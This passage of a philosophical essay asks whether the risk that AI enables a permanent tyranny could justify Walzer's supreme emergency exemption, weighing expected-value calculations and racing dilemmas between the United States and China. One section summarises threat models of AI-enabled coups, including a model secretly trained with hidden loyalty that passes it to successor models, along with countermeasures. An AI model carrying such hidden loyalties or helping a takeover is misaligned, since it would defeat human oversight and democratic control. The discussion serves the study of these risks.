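But in the same passage Walzer sets aside threats to a community's territory, prestige or "governmental structure". A foreign power that fixed only who ruled would not end a community's ongoingness as he describes it. Fixing what every later generation could believe would be much closer to what he fears. A ruling party that locked in its power at home might even preserve the national way of life better than a free country would, by forbidding change. That counts as a loss of continuity only if we add that each generation should be able to revise what it inherits, which is the argument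 about correction again.

Critics often accuse Walzer of caring more about communities than about individuals. Reiner (2017), in *'Supreme Emergencies', ontological holism, and rights to communal membership*, replies that Walzer values a community only because it matters to its members, whose identities it shapes. This makes his view more attractive, but it gives less reason to think that permanence strengthens the emergency case. Someone born 400 years into a new order would have an identity shaped by that order and might not miss the old one. The loss would fall most heavily on the first few generations, who would suffer it whether the regime lasted 200 years or forever.

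### Threats that would qualify anyway

Walzer describes the consequences of a final Nazi victory as "literally beyond calculation, immeasurably awful". He does not say how long Nazi rule would have lasted, and the murder of whole peoples would have been enough for his case even if the regime had collapsed after 20 years. If an AI-equipped rival planned something similar, its victims could claim an emergency without showing that it could rule forever, and permanence would add nothing to their claim.

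Even where permanence is not needed to establish an emergency, it might justify larger risks during one. The limit Walzer keeps in an emergency is that the measures must not cause a disaster worse than the one they prevent. Suppose an attack on a rival's data centres carried a 5% risk of nuclear war. That risk might be too high to take to prevent a tyranny that would fall within 20 years, but acceptable to prevent one that would last for thousands of years.

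Permanence could also matter to people who reject Walzer's exemption altogether. Alex Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, argues that an army may never target civilians deliberately, because there are always morally better alternatives, and often strategically better ones too. But he accepts that an army may attack a military target even if it foresees that civilians will die as a side effect, and that leaders may take greater risks of this kind when the threat is greater. On his view, the threat of a very long tyranny might justify a strike on a military computing centre that would foreseeably kill some of the people living nearby, though no length of tyranny could excuse deliberately bombing civilians.

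### A lasting tyranny without mass murder

Permanence would make the most difference if it could make a tyranny qualify as an emergency when it otherwise would not. In a hypothetical country, the ruling party uses AI to stay in power for 5,000 years. It feeds and houses its people well, and they keep their language and religion, but they can't vote, publish criticism, found a party or emigrate. Machines spot potential rebels so early that the police rarely have to do more than warn them. If this regime were going to last only 50 years, hardly anyone would think that preventing it excused killing innocent people.

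Walzer's own answer is uncertain because his threshold varies. Primoratz finds four versions of it in his writing: a threat to morality itself, an age of barbarism in which whole peoples are exterminated or enslaved, the extermination or enslavement of a single nation, and a threat to the "survival and freedom" of a political community. The well-fed tyranny, if imposed from abroad, might meet the last of these even if it were brief. It would meet the second and third only if its subjects counted as slaves, and Primoratz notes that people have used "enslavement" for everything from ancient slavery to Communist rule in Eastern Europe. Walzer may not have meant any of these phrases as a precise test. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* argues that he was thinking aloud, responsibly, rather than proposing a change to the laws of war.

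Primoratz dismisses the idea of a threat to morality itself, because people go on making moral judgements even in the worst conditions, as both inmates and guards did in Nazi and Soviet camps. A regime that could choose the values of everyone born under it might come closer to threatening morality than the camps did. Its subjects would still have moral beliefs, but they would never have a reason to question the values the regime had chosen for them.

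The duration argument would reach the threshold by adding up harm over time. Suppose the regime executed 1,200 dissidents a year. Over 5,000 years it would kill 6 million people, about the number of Jews the Nazis murdered. But road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or 6 million every five years, and nobody calls traffic a supreme emergency. Accidents are not murders, and the executions would be a grave wrong, but the comparison suggests that the Holocaust's horror does not lie only in its total. The Nazis set out to destroy an entire people and came close to doing it in much of Europe within a few years, which makes the Holocaust a different kind of event from killings that reach the same total over millennia.

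Letting duration count would also open the exemption to a great many people. The philosopher Stephen Nathanson, whom Primoratz discusses, argues that people who have lived under brutal rule for years will naturally see their situation as a supreme emergency, and that Walzer could not easily show they are wrong. Nathanson means this as a reason to have no exemption at all. If long oppression were enough, opponents of the Kim family, which has ruled North Korea since 1948, could claim a licence to bomb civilians. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) defends Walzer's doctrine partly by arguing that it is tightly limited. That argument would fail if enough years could turn any dictatorship into an emergency.

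Finality isn't enough by itself to reach the threshold, though it might seem a better way to do so because it looks like a difference of kind. Suppose an asteroid is about to hit New York, and the United States can save the city only by diverting the asteroid to Libya. The deaths in New York would be as final as any others. Yet Daniel Statman, another critic of Walzer's reasoning, says that the United States may not divert it, and Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, agrees. The permanence of a harm does not by itself justify killing other innocent people to prevent it.

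Benbaji identifies that something else as the kind of wrong involved. He is answering Statman's puzzle about a small, decent country that a large, evil one is about to exterminate. Suppose the small country has 1 million people and can save itself only with weapons that will kill 2 million innocent people in the large one. Many people who accept the exemption think it covers this case too, although the attack would be wrong if only the number of lives mattered. Statman thinks the best explanation is self-defence, since a person may kill ten guilty attackers to save his own life, but he rejects it because children and street cleaners in the large country are not attacking anyone. He concludes that the exemption has no moral basis.

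Benbaji tries to rescue it by counting rights violations as well as deaths, and giving some violations much more weight than others. Ordinary murderers want money or power and usually know, at some level, that their victims have rights. A dehumanising murderer thinks his victims have no moral worth and that he is doing good by killing them. Benbaji holds that this kind of murder is worse, and that a regime built on such beliefs is immeasurably worse than the unjust killings needed to stop it. The small country may therefore kill more people than it saves, because its killings violate rights but do not deny anyone's humanity.

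If the number of victims matters so little, it is hard to see why the number of years should matter much more. The well-fed tyranny oppresses people without treating them as worthless, so it lacks the feature that Benbaji considers decisive. But Benbaji does let numbers count when other things are equal, and allows that a huge amount of ordinary harm can outweigh a little dehumanisation. So in principle, enough years of ordinary oppression could outweigh the killing of some civilians. He acknowledges that this kind of weighing seems to permit killing a few civilians to prevent a proportionately small evil, and says he has dealt with that problem in other work.

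Benbaji's account also suggests a different worry about AI. Drexler feared that rulers who no longer needed workers might get rid of their people. A regime that came to see its subjects as worthless could, within a few years, commit the kind of evil Benbaji has in mind, and its victims would have a claim to the exemption regardless of how long the regime was expected to last.

Permanence matters least on the account of supreme emergency given by Brian Orend, who has written a book on Walzer's ethics of war. Orend imagines a man who saves himself from a murderer by using a bystander as a human shield. The act is wrong, but we might excuse it because he was too terrified to choose properly. Orend thinks a nation in a supreme emergency similarly faces a "moral tragedy" in which every option is wrong, and that it will fight for survival by any means it has. He offers five practical rules: act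 only as a last resort, declare publicly what you intend, ask other countries for help, aim only at survival, and have a reasonable chance of success. None of them concerns how long the harm would last. That is unsurprising, because the excuse depends on terror, and a person afraid of being killed does not become more afraid on learning that the killer's regime will outlive him by 5,000 years.

Primoratz objects that leaders make these decisions in committees, with time to think, rather than in a blind panic, and that colleagues would send anyone who panicked out of the room. Records show that Britain decided to bomb German cities this way. The objection is even stronger for lock-in. Officials would infer that danger from forecasts and discuss it for months, so terror about events thousands of years away could hardly excuse their decision.

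Primoratz's own view is narrower than Walzer's. He allows deliberate attacks on civilians only to prevent a "moral disaster", meaning the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land. He also requires very strong reasons to believe that the attack will work and that nothing else will, and he rejects Walzer's idea that a desperate leader may wager other people's lives. He excludes enslavement because it is less terrible than extermination and less final. If enslavement were permanent, only the second reason would no longer apply.

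Primoratz's standard of finality is not very strict, however. Stalin deported the entire Chechen people in 1944, and they began returning home in 1957. If expulsion counts as final even though some peoples have returned, then an enslavement that nobody could ever end should count at least as much. Primoratz leaves it off his list because he judges that even permanent slaves are better off than the dead. Many people would agree, though perhaps not about the worst forms of slavery.

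| View | What makes a danger extreme enough | Would the well-fed tyranny qualify? | What permanence would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walzer | A threat to a community's survival and deepest values | Doubtful, unless it ended a people's way of life | The loss of any chance to recover that way of life |
| Orend | A struggle for survival so desperate that people can't choose freely | No | Nothing |
| Primoratz | Extermination or expulsion of a whole people | No | Finality, though not the same enormity |
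| Benbaji | A murderous regime that denies its victims' humanity | No, unless it came to treat people as worthless | A larger total, which counts for less than the kind of evil |
| Bellamy | Nothing | No | A reason to accept more unintended deaths |

None of these views clearly implies that duration can turn the well-fed tyranny into a supreme emergency. Permanence is more likely to make the difference for a regime already near the threshold, such as one that would hold a people in something like slavery. Lock-in would remove the hope of rescue that such a people could once have had. So the fourth premise is too broad. It should depend on what the regime would do to people as well as how long it would do it.

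### Counting expected years

Some readers will reject thresholds and prefer to multiply the probability of each outcome by how bad it would be. On this approach, a 1% chance of 5,000 years of tyranny equals 50 expected years. It is therefore as bad as a certain 50-year tyranny, even though there is a 99% chance that no tyranny would occur.

The result depends heavily on what "permanent" means. Suppose the regime has a 1% chance of falling each year, which would make it much more durable than the average recent dictatorship, whose annual risk was 3.7%. Its expected length is 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100 years, and its chance of lasting 5,000 years is less than one in a billion billion. A 1% chance that such a regime takes power therefore amounts to one expected year of tyranny, rather than the 50 it would amount to if the regime were sure to last 5,000 years. The calculation is the same even if the regime's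 founders sincerely intend it to last forever and its enemies sincerely fear that it will.

| Chance that the tyranny begins | Average length | Expected years of tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years (1% annual hazard) | 1 |
| 1% | 1,000 years (0.1% annual hazard) | 10 |
| 1% | 5,000 years | 50 |
| One in a billion | 1 trillion years | 1,000 |

When the hazard is uncertain, the most extreme possibility can dominate the regime's expected length, just as it can dominate the chance of survival. If an analyst is 99% sure that the regime would last 100 years on average, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it would last a million, its expected length is about 10,100 years, which is longer than recorded history.

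In the last row of the table, a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion-year tyranny comes to 1,000 expected years. A government that cared only about expected years would rather remove that chance than prevent a 900-year tyranny that was otherwise certain to happen. Philosophers call this problem "fanaticism", because an outcome that will almost certainly never happen determines every decision. Under this reasoning, anyone could justify an extreme measure by imagining a long enough tyranny.

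One response is to ignore any probability below some floor, but any floor is arbitrary, and small risks add up. With a floor of one in a million, a government would ignore 1,000 separate dangers that each had a one-in-two-million chance, although the chance of at least one happening would be about one in 2,000. Another response is to give extra years less and less weight, so that the total can never exceed some limit. This avoids fanaticism but gives up the claim that a tyranny of a million years is vastly worse than one of a thousand.

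Tiny chances count against emergency measures as well as for them. An attack on a rival's data centres has a small chance of starting a war that ends humanity, or of bringing a worse regime to power elsewhere. When the outcome could last a trillion years, a difference of one in a billion between the chances for and against acting would settle the decision, and nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely.

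Neither a 1% chance of lock-in nor a 0.1% chance is tiny in this sense. But any particular measure should be judged by how much it would reduce the risk. If an act of sabotage lowered the chance of a 5,000-year tyranny from 1% to 0.99%, it would prevent half an expected year of tyranny. An analyst should weigh that half-year, not the full 50 expected years, against the harm the sabotage would do.

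### How continuing risk shrinks the stakes

These sums also assume that people would otherwise stay free for the whole period. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines a similar assumption about human extinction. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and humanity has the same chance, *r*, of dying out in each century. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals the value of 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1% per century and four centuries if it is 20%.

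Suppose every century carries the same risk, and somebody could remove all of this century's risk without affecting later ones. The gain would be *v*, the value of a single century, whether the risk was 20% or 0.1%. If the risk is high, humanity will probably not survive for long even if it survives this century. This result is surprising because people who think humanity is in great danger usually also think that reducing the danger now has astronomical value.

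The same arithmetic applies to a permanent loss of freedom. If a free world has a 20% chance in each century of falling to a tyranny that never ends, removing this century's risk completely would add one century of freedom on average. The gain is only one century because a later tyranny, just as permanent, would probably arrive anyway. An all-out effort now is worth much more than that only if the danger is concentrated in the present.

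Thorstad calls the equivalent claim about extinction the "time of perils" hypothesis. He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for a weekend and the other for a year, and both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should do a great deal to improve her odds. The second has practically no chance of surviving the year, so she might do better to enjoy the days she has.

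He also gives figures for a world where the risk of extinction is 20% per century during a dangerous period and 0.1% per century afterwards. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If it lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4 of a century, and if it lasts 50, 0.1. People who think a race for AGI will settle everything are in effect assuming a very short dangerous period.

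Aschenbrenner defended a version of this hypothesis in 2020, before he became known for his views on AI. In his economic model, as people grow richer they care less about extra consumption and more about staying alive, so they spend more on safety until the risk of extinction falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but doubts it for two reasons. First, the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about extinction worry about new technology. Second, its conclusion holds only if societies divide their resources optimally between consumption and safety, which they have not done so far.

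Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage every risk. Even if it did, that entity's lasting control would itself be a form of lock-in, so someone who fears lock-in can't comfortably rely on it to make a free future last.

Continuing risk can even reverse the duration argument. Suppose a century in a free world is worth 100 points and a century under the well-fed tyranny is worth 60, since life there is unfree but still worth living. If the free world has a 20% chance of extinction each century, its expected future is worth 400 points. If the tyranny prevents extinction and lasts 50 centuries, it is worth 3,000. By this reckoning, the tyranny would be better the longer it lasted. Few people would welcome it on these grounds, and the rest must think that freedom, or the ability to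 correct mistakes, matters in a way that adding up good and bad years leaves out.

### Whether citizens must pay for the far future

Even if the far future matters as much as the largest of these numbers imply, a democratic government might not be entitled to act on them. Shulman and Thornley argue this about policies to prevent human extinction and the collapse of civilisation. A government that saw the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad could justify almost any sacrifice today for a minuscule reduction in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care, or build underground colonies whose residents never came out and trained to restart civilisation. Most citizens do not care that much about the far future, so the government would lose their support. Shulman and Thornley think such a policy would fail, and that there are also clear moral objections to imposing it.

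Carl Shulman also co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, so someone can take very long lock-in seriously and still think that governments should not base policy on stakes that large.

He and Elliott Thornley recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, based on what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. They consider a $400 billion package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. If it lowered the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade, it would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. They put the benefit at $646 billion, using a high discount rate and the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, $7 million per life, so the package is worth buying even for people who care nothing about future generations.

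They would also let citizens pay to help the far future. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects that mainly help later generations, such as shelters. A government could treat lock-in the same way, by asking what people would pay to reduce their own risk of living under a tyranny and adding what they would give to protect their distant descendants. This would probably support well-funded security at AI laboratories, but a policy that exposed everyone now alive to a serious risk of nuclear war would be much harder to justify.

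Supporters of the lock-in argument can reasonably reply that lock-in would also harm people alive today. If a global tyranny began in 2035, a woman who was then 30 might spend 50 years under it, and her children might spend their whole lives under it. She could want her government to prevent that without any unusual concern for the far future, and the government could ask her to make large sacrifices for her own sake.

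The reply makes the danger a legitimate reason for government action, but that reason doesn't depend on permanence. The woman would lose the same 50 years whether the tyranny lasted 50 years or 5 million. If she also cares about her children and grandchildren, a tyranny of a century or so would do nearly all the harm she would make sacrifices to avoid. The reply is also weaker if the rival locks in its rule only at home, because most of the living people harmed would then be the rival's own citizens, while people in other countries would make the sacrifices.

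Permanence would matter much more to people now alive if medicine could stop ageing, because some of them might then live under the regime for thousands of years. But this would require a treatment that does not exist and a regime willing to share it with its subjects.

A majority can legitimately vote to tax itself for the sake of people in the year 7000, but it can't consent on behalf of foreign civilians whom an attack would kill. Those civilians had no vote, and they may care no more about the far future than anyone else does.

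## Applying the same test to one's own side

The argument's fifth premise holds that a lead for one's own side carries a much smaller risk of lock-in than a rival's lead does. A reader can test how much the argument depends on this premise by putting her own side in the rival's place in the other premises. Aschenbrenner and Amodei write mainly for Americans, so the natural side to test is the United States.

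The first two premises, about what AI would make possible, still hold when applied to one's own side. Robot soldiers that never refuse an order would obey a president as reliably as they would obey a general secretary. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's methods for storing aims and detecting drift from them would work as well in Washington as in Beijing.

The third premise mostly holds too. Of the five steps from an AI lead to worldwide lock-in, only the leaders' wish to make the outcome permanent clearly depends on what kind of state is ahead. The United States might find some of the other steps easier than China would, because it already has the lead and a worldwide network of alliances.

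The fourth premise, that permanence makes a tyranny much worse, is more worrying when applied to the United States. If China's rulers locked in their power at home, free countries would still exist elsewhere. But if a tyrant took over the United States while it had a decisive advantage, no free country would be strong enough to oppose him. This is close to Jaspers's fear of a despotism with no free country left outside it.

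The case for treating the two leads differently therefore depends almost entirely on the fifth premise. A Chinese official could make the same argument about an American lead, and that argument would depend on the fifth premise just as much.

### What Aschenbrenner and Amodei concede

Neither man claims his own side is safe. Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence will let those who control it crush dissent and "lock in their grand plan for humanity". He thinks "anyone" will find this "terrible temptation" hard to resist, and he makes no exception for Americans. He hopes the country can rely instead on the wisdom of the Framers of the American constitution. But the Framers designed a government that would always need people to carry out its orders.

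Amodei ranks the groups he worries about and puts democracies that compete in AI second, behind the Chinese Communist Party but ahead of undemocratic countries that merely host large data centres and ahead of AI companies like his own. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop their armies and intelligence agencies from turning on their own people. Amodei worries that AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around these safeguards, some of which are already eroding in some democracies. He compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

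He would therefore arm democracies within limits. He considers using AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He finds autonomous weapons a harder case, because Ukraine and Taiwan may need them to defend themselves. His main fear is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the dangers are. Someone who ranks democracies second might think an American tyranny is half as likely as a Chinese one, or a hundredth as likely. The emergency argument holds only if an American tyranny is close to a hundredth as likely.

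### Why an American lead might be much safer

There are good reasons to think the gap is large. Nobody can be elected president of the United States more than twice. The opposition expects to govern again before long, so it has a strong interest in stopping the president from using AI to stay in office. A president who tried would have to get past Congress, the courts, the state governments, the press, and the officers and engineers whose help he needed. If five such groups each had an independent 40% chance of stopping him, his chance of getting past them all would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

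China has few comparable obstacles. The Communist Party controls the courts, the press and the army, so leaders who used AI to secure their rule would be extending existing policy. An American president who tried this would have to break the law, and many people would have the motive and the means to expose him.

Allies could also restrain an American government. Only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company makes most of those chips. Amodei's proposed coalition would also formally require its members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. Each member would keep authority over its own affairs.

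Free societies can also correct mistakes that most of their voters make sincerely. In 1959 about two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a referendum rejected giving women the vote in national elections, but in 1971 about two-thirds accepted it. Between the two referendums, supporters kept arguing and several cantons tried women's suffrage, and nobody had to overthrow the government to change the law.

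Aschenbrenner is unsure what the right values are, and his defence of democracy relies on this kind of change. He quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark, from a 1919 Supreme Court dissent, that "time has upset many fighting faiths". The court upheld long prison sentences for people who had distributed leaflets against American intervention in Russia, but it later came much closer to Holmes's view of free speech.

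If a democracy made something permanent, it might choose the means of changing course, such as regular elections and freedom of speech. Some democracies already try to protect these. Schupmann's *Militant Democracy and Political Liberalism* discusses constitutions that use measures such as party bans to stop antidemocrats from abolishing democracy by legal means. Germany's constitution goes further and forbids any amendment that would end democratic government or the protection of human dignity. If such a guarantee became permanent, most people would welcome that lock-in.

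Together, these points make a strong case that an American lead would be safer today. Anyone who calls a rival's lead an emergency also has to show that an American lead would stay safer once AI could do the work of the people who now restrain the government.

### Whether the checks would survive the technology

Democratic checks depend on people. A court has no army, so it relies on officials to carry out its rulings. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* traces modern democracy to this dependence, since industrial countries needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology and stay competitive. AGI could reverse that, because a government that no longer needed its citizens' work would have less reason to give them power.

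South Korea showed how much human reluctance can matter. On the night of 3 December 2024, its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Legislators got into the building anyway, some by climbing fences, and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Yoon gave in about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it said the legislators could act quickly partly because citizens resisted and partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines that fully obeyed their orders might have sealed the building before the legislators could vote.

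AI would weaken some checks more than others. It could replace soldiers and officials, but an election would still take place unless somebody prevented it. In the example of the president who must get past five groups, suppose AI let him do without the cooperation of three of them. Even with no change to the constitution, his chance of success would rise from 8% to 0.6², or 36%.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes three routes to a takeover. In the first, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. In the second, someone at an AI company secretly trains a model to serve him. The model passes this hidden loyalty on to the successors it helps to build, and eventually the army buys a system that has it. In the third, a few people keep the most capable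 models to themselves and use them to plan strategy, hack their opponents or design weapons, and nobody else has AI good enough to stop them.

All three routes are open in a democracy, and a secret loyalty needs no public support. The paper's recommendations indicate what a safe lead would require. Independent experts would inspect models for hidden loyalties. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person would direct enough military AI to stage a coup. More than one institution would have access to the strongest models.

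The paper describes a kind of coup that AI might make possible but that nobody has yet carried out. Finnveden also co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, so the two works are not independent. But it is hard to accept his reasoning about how a dictator could use loyal AI while ignoring his argument about how an elected leader could become that dictator.

### Who controls the strongest American models

Private companies own the strongest American models and normally decide who may use them, but in 2026 the federal government began to take a larger part in those decisions. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export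 controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

This episode supports both sides of the debate about asymmetry. The executive branch made a leading company withdraw its best products without an AI licensing law from Congress. But the models were back within three weeks, and the press could investigate and criticise the government's actions. Several competing companies also have models of roughly similar ability, which makes it hard for one person to control all of American AI.

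Amodei wants a stronger and more predictable system. He proposes that outside experts test the most powerful models, and that the government be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk in one of four areas, such as biological weapons or loss of control. He also wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", because a government that can block models can use that power to reward its friends. He has an obvious interest, since he heads the company whose models the government made unavailable. But his broader conclusion, that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, applies to his own company too.

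Amodei's proposals for protecting citizens directly address the problem of obedient machines. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders, and judges might have access to an off switch. The government could not use fully autonomous weapons against Americans, or buy their personal data from companies for bulk analysis. Anyone facing government action in court would be entitled to AI at least as capable as the government's. Amodei presented these in June 2026 as ideas to consider, and they can't support an argument that relies on American safeguards until they are in force.

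### How an emergency would weaken the safeguards

Even if a democracy's lead is safer in ordinary times, a declared emergency could make it less safe. *The Ethics of Emergency*, a chapter on terrorism and the rule of law, opens with a warning from Machiavelli. If a republic gets used to ignoring its laws for good purposes, he writes, people will soon ignore them for bad ones on the same pretext. His remedy is to set legal rules for emergencies in advance.

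The Roman republic had such rules. In a crisis it could appoint a dictator, who normally held office for no more than six months. The system worked for centuries, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Germany's Weimar constitution also gave the president emergency powers. In February 1933, after a fire at the parliament building, President Hindenburg used them at Hitler's request to suspend civil liberties. The decree stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945.

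Most emergencies in democracies do far less damage, but they can last for decades. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it for more than 45 years. An emergency based on AI could be even harder to end. A war ends with a surrender or a treaty, but a rival could catch up at any time, so there would always be a reason to keep the special powers.

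Some measures that would help win a race would also reduce the number of people able to object. Aschenbrenner wants to "lock down" the AI laboratories and expects the government to bring AGI development into a single national project. Better security would make it harder for China to steal American models, but it could also make it harder for legislators, journalists and outside experts to find out what the project was building and whom it would obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any central project against coups.

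Aschenbrenner reasonably replies that a two-year lead would leave time to deal with safety, while a two-month lead would force everyone to rush. A government could use some of the two years for inspections and legal safeguards too. But the rival could catch up while the government looked for secret loyalties, and a government that regarded the rival's progress as a supreme emergency would find it very hard to give up part of its lead.

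So the fifth premise depends partly on what the United States does to stay ahead. An American lead that several companies and institutions share, under rules that courts can enforce, would carry much less risk than one that a president won by putting everything under his own control.

### Whether a free society should make its values permanent

A democracy could also lock in something bad without a coup, because sincere majorities have been wrong about serious matters. The American constitution of 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and forbade amending this rule before then. In early 1861, hoping to stop southern states from seceding, two-thirds of the members voting in each house of Congress approved an amendment meant to protect slavery forever. It would have barred any later amendment that let Congress abolish slavery in a state. A few states ratified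 it before the Civil War made it irrelevant, and in 1865 the country abolished slavery by constitutional amendment.

Congress acted legally, and many members who supported the 1861 amendment sincerely believed they were saving the country. The amendment would have been bad enough as words on paper, though a later generation could have found a way around it. If the states had ratified it and had machines able to enforce it, slavery might have continued no matter how many voters changed their minds.

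Rights that nearly everyone now supports raise a subtler problem, because people disagree about what those rights require. In 1868 the United States promised everyone "the equal protection of the laws". The Supreme Court decided in 1896 that these words allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 that the same words forbade it in public schools. An AI system that stored the wishes of the Congress of the 1860s, which funded segregated schools in Washington, might have reached the 1896 answer every time.

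Schupmann responds to a related objection, that entrenching parts of a constitution can look undemocratic, by drawing on the philosopher John Rawls. The objection is easier to answer if later generations still have a way to change those parts. Germany's constitution protects its core from amendment, but the whole constitution lapses if the German people freely adopt a new one, so changing the core is very hard but not impossible. An AI guardian that nobody could switch off would leave later generations no such option, which would remove much of the reason for trusting a democracy more than a dictatorship.

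A locked-in democracy would still be less bad than a locked-in dictatorship. Elections and free speech are probably worth making very durable, since people need them to discover their other mistakes. But "our values are better" is a poor reason to make all of our present values permanent, and Aschenbrenner rejects it as his reason for fearing a dictator's superintelligence.

### An illustrative comparison

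A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the risk from one's own side affects the case for racing. It leaves out the dangers of war and accidents.

Suppose the United States has a 60% chance of leading when AI becomes powerful enough to matter, and China leads otherwise. A Chinese lead has a 10% chance of ending in lock-in, with a badness of 100. An American lead has a 4% chance of ending in lock-in, with a badness of 60 because some freedom might survive. These assumptions favour the United States considerably. The expected harm is 40% × 10% × 100 = 4 from a Chinese lead and 60% × 4% × 60 = 1.44 from an American lead, for a total of 5.44.

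An all-out race would raise the chance of an American lead to 75%. If nothing else changed, expected harm would fall to 4.30. But suppose racing also concentrates power and removes safeguards, raising the chance of lock-in under an American lead from 4% to 6%.

| | No race | Race, safeguards intact | Race, safeguards weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the United States leads | 60% | 75% | 75% |
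| Chance of lock-in if it does | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Expected harm from a Chinese lead | 4.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Expected harm from an American lead | 1.44 | 1.80 | 2.70 |
| Total expected harm | 5.44 | 4.30 | 5.20 |
| Total chance of lock-in | 6.4% | 5.5% | 7.0% |

The race still reduces the expected harm, but by 0.24 instead of 1.14. Raising the risk at home by two percentage points cancels almost four-fifths of the benefit. If that risk rose to 6.6%, the race would do more harm than good.

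In the last row, where safeguards are weaker, the race makes lock-in *more* likely overall. It reduces expected harm only because the calculation treats American lock-in as less bad. If American lock-in had a badness of 72 instead of 60, the race would slightly increase expected harm. Someone who supports the race because any permanent tyranny would be an unparalleled disaster can't also assume that her own country's version would be much less bad.

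The answer depends on these numbers. If China's chance of lock-in were 30%, racing would be clearly worthwhile on this measure even with weaker safeguards, cutting expected harm from 13.44 to 10.20. The fifth premise therefore requires an American lead to be safer by enough to outweigh the risk that racing adds.

### If each side calls the other's lead an emergency

China's leaders can make these calculations too, and they can read what Americans write. Aschenbrenner says a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would mean "complete dominance". A state that strong could break the promise of noninterference in his proposed deal whenever it liked. Amodei wants democracies to use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". An official in Beijing who read both essays might reasonably conclude that an American lead threatened China's independence.

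Walzer's doctrine doesn't clearly prevent the official from calling this an emergency. Primoratz quotes Walzer's view that the survival and freedom of political communities "are the highest values of international society", and Walzer is inclined to extend the exemption to a threat against a single nation. He doesn't count the loss of a particular form of government, so a danger to the Communist Party's rule would not be enough, but it might be enough if foreigners threatened to control permanently what Chinese people could do and believe. On the evidence of capability alone, the official could argue that the United States is closer to having that power over China than the reverse.

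People have always found it easy to believe that they face extreme danger. Bellamy observes that every nation at war thinks so, and that the perpetrators of the massacres in Rwanda and Bosnia in the 1990s insisted that they were protecting their own nations' security. *Contemporary Terrorist Organizations and the Threat to Michael Walzer's Defense* (2009) argues that Walzer's reasoning is broad enough for terrorists to adopt, although he wants to exclude them. Walzer can rightly reply that a false claim of emergency excuses nothing, but each side would judge its own claim, using secret intelligence and guesses about the other's plans.

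On the weaker reading of the doctrine, an emergency excuses a wrong without making it right, and it can excuse both sides at once. If two frightened people attack each other, each honestly believing the other is about to kill him, an observer may decline to blame either. This is a reasonable way to judge them afterwards, but as a policy for two nuclear-armed states, it would remove the restraint on both when each most needed the other to hold back.

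The same problem appears in the illustrative numbers. Suppose a Chinese analyst makes the American analyst's assumptions in reverse. She thinks an American lead has a 10% chance of lock-in with a badness of 100, and a Chinese lead has a 4% chance with a badness of 60. If China races alone, its chance of leading rises from 40% to 55%, and the risk of lock-in from its own lead rises from 4% to 6%. If both countries race, their efforts cancel out and the United States again has a 60% chance of leading. Each analyst still assumes the other country's lead carries a 10% risk.

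| | Expected harm by the American estimate | Expected harm by the Chinese estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 5.44 | 6.96 |
| Only the United States races | 5.20 | 8.10 |
| Only China races | 6.58 | 6.48 |
| Both race | 6.16 | 7.44 |

Each analyst expects less harm if her own country races, whatever the other country does. But when both race, each expects more harm than if neither did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. China also gains twice as much as the United States from racing alone (0.48 against 0.24), because a country that is less likely to lead is less likely to suffer from its own weakened safeguards. So if the danger of lock-in excuses an all-out race by the country in front, it excuses one by the country behind even more.

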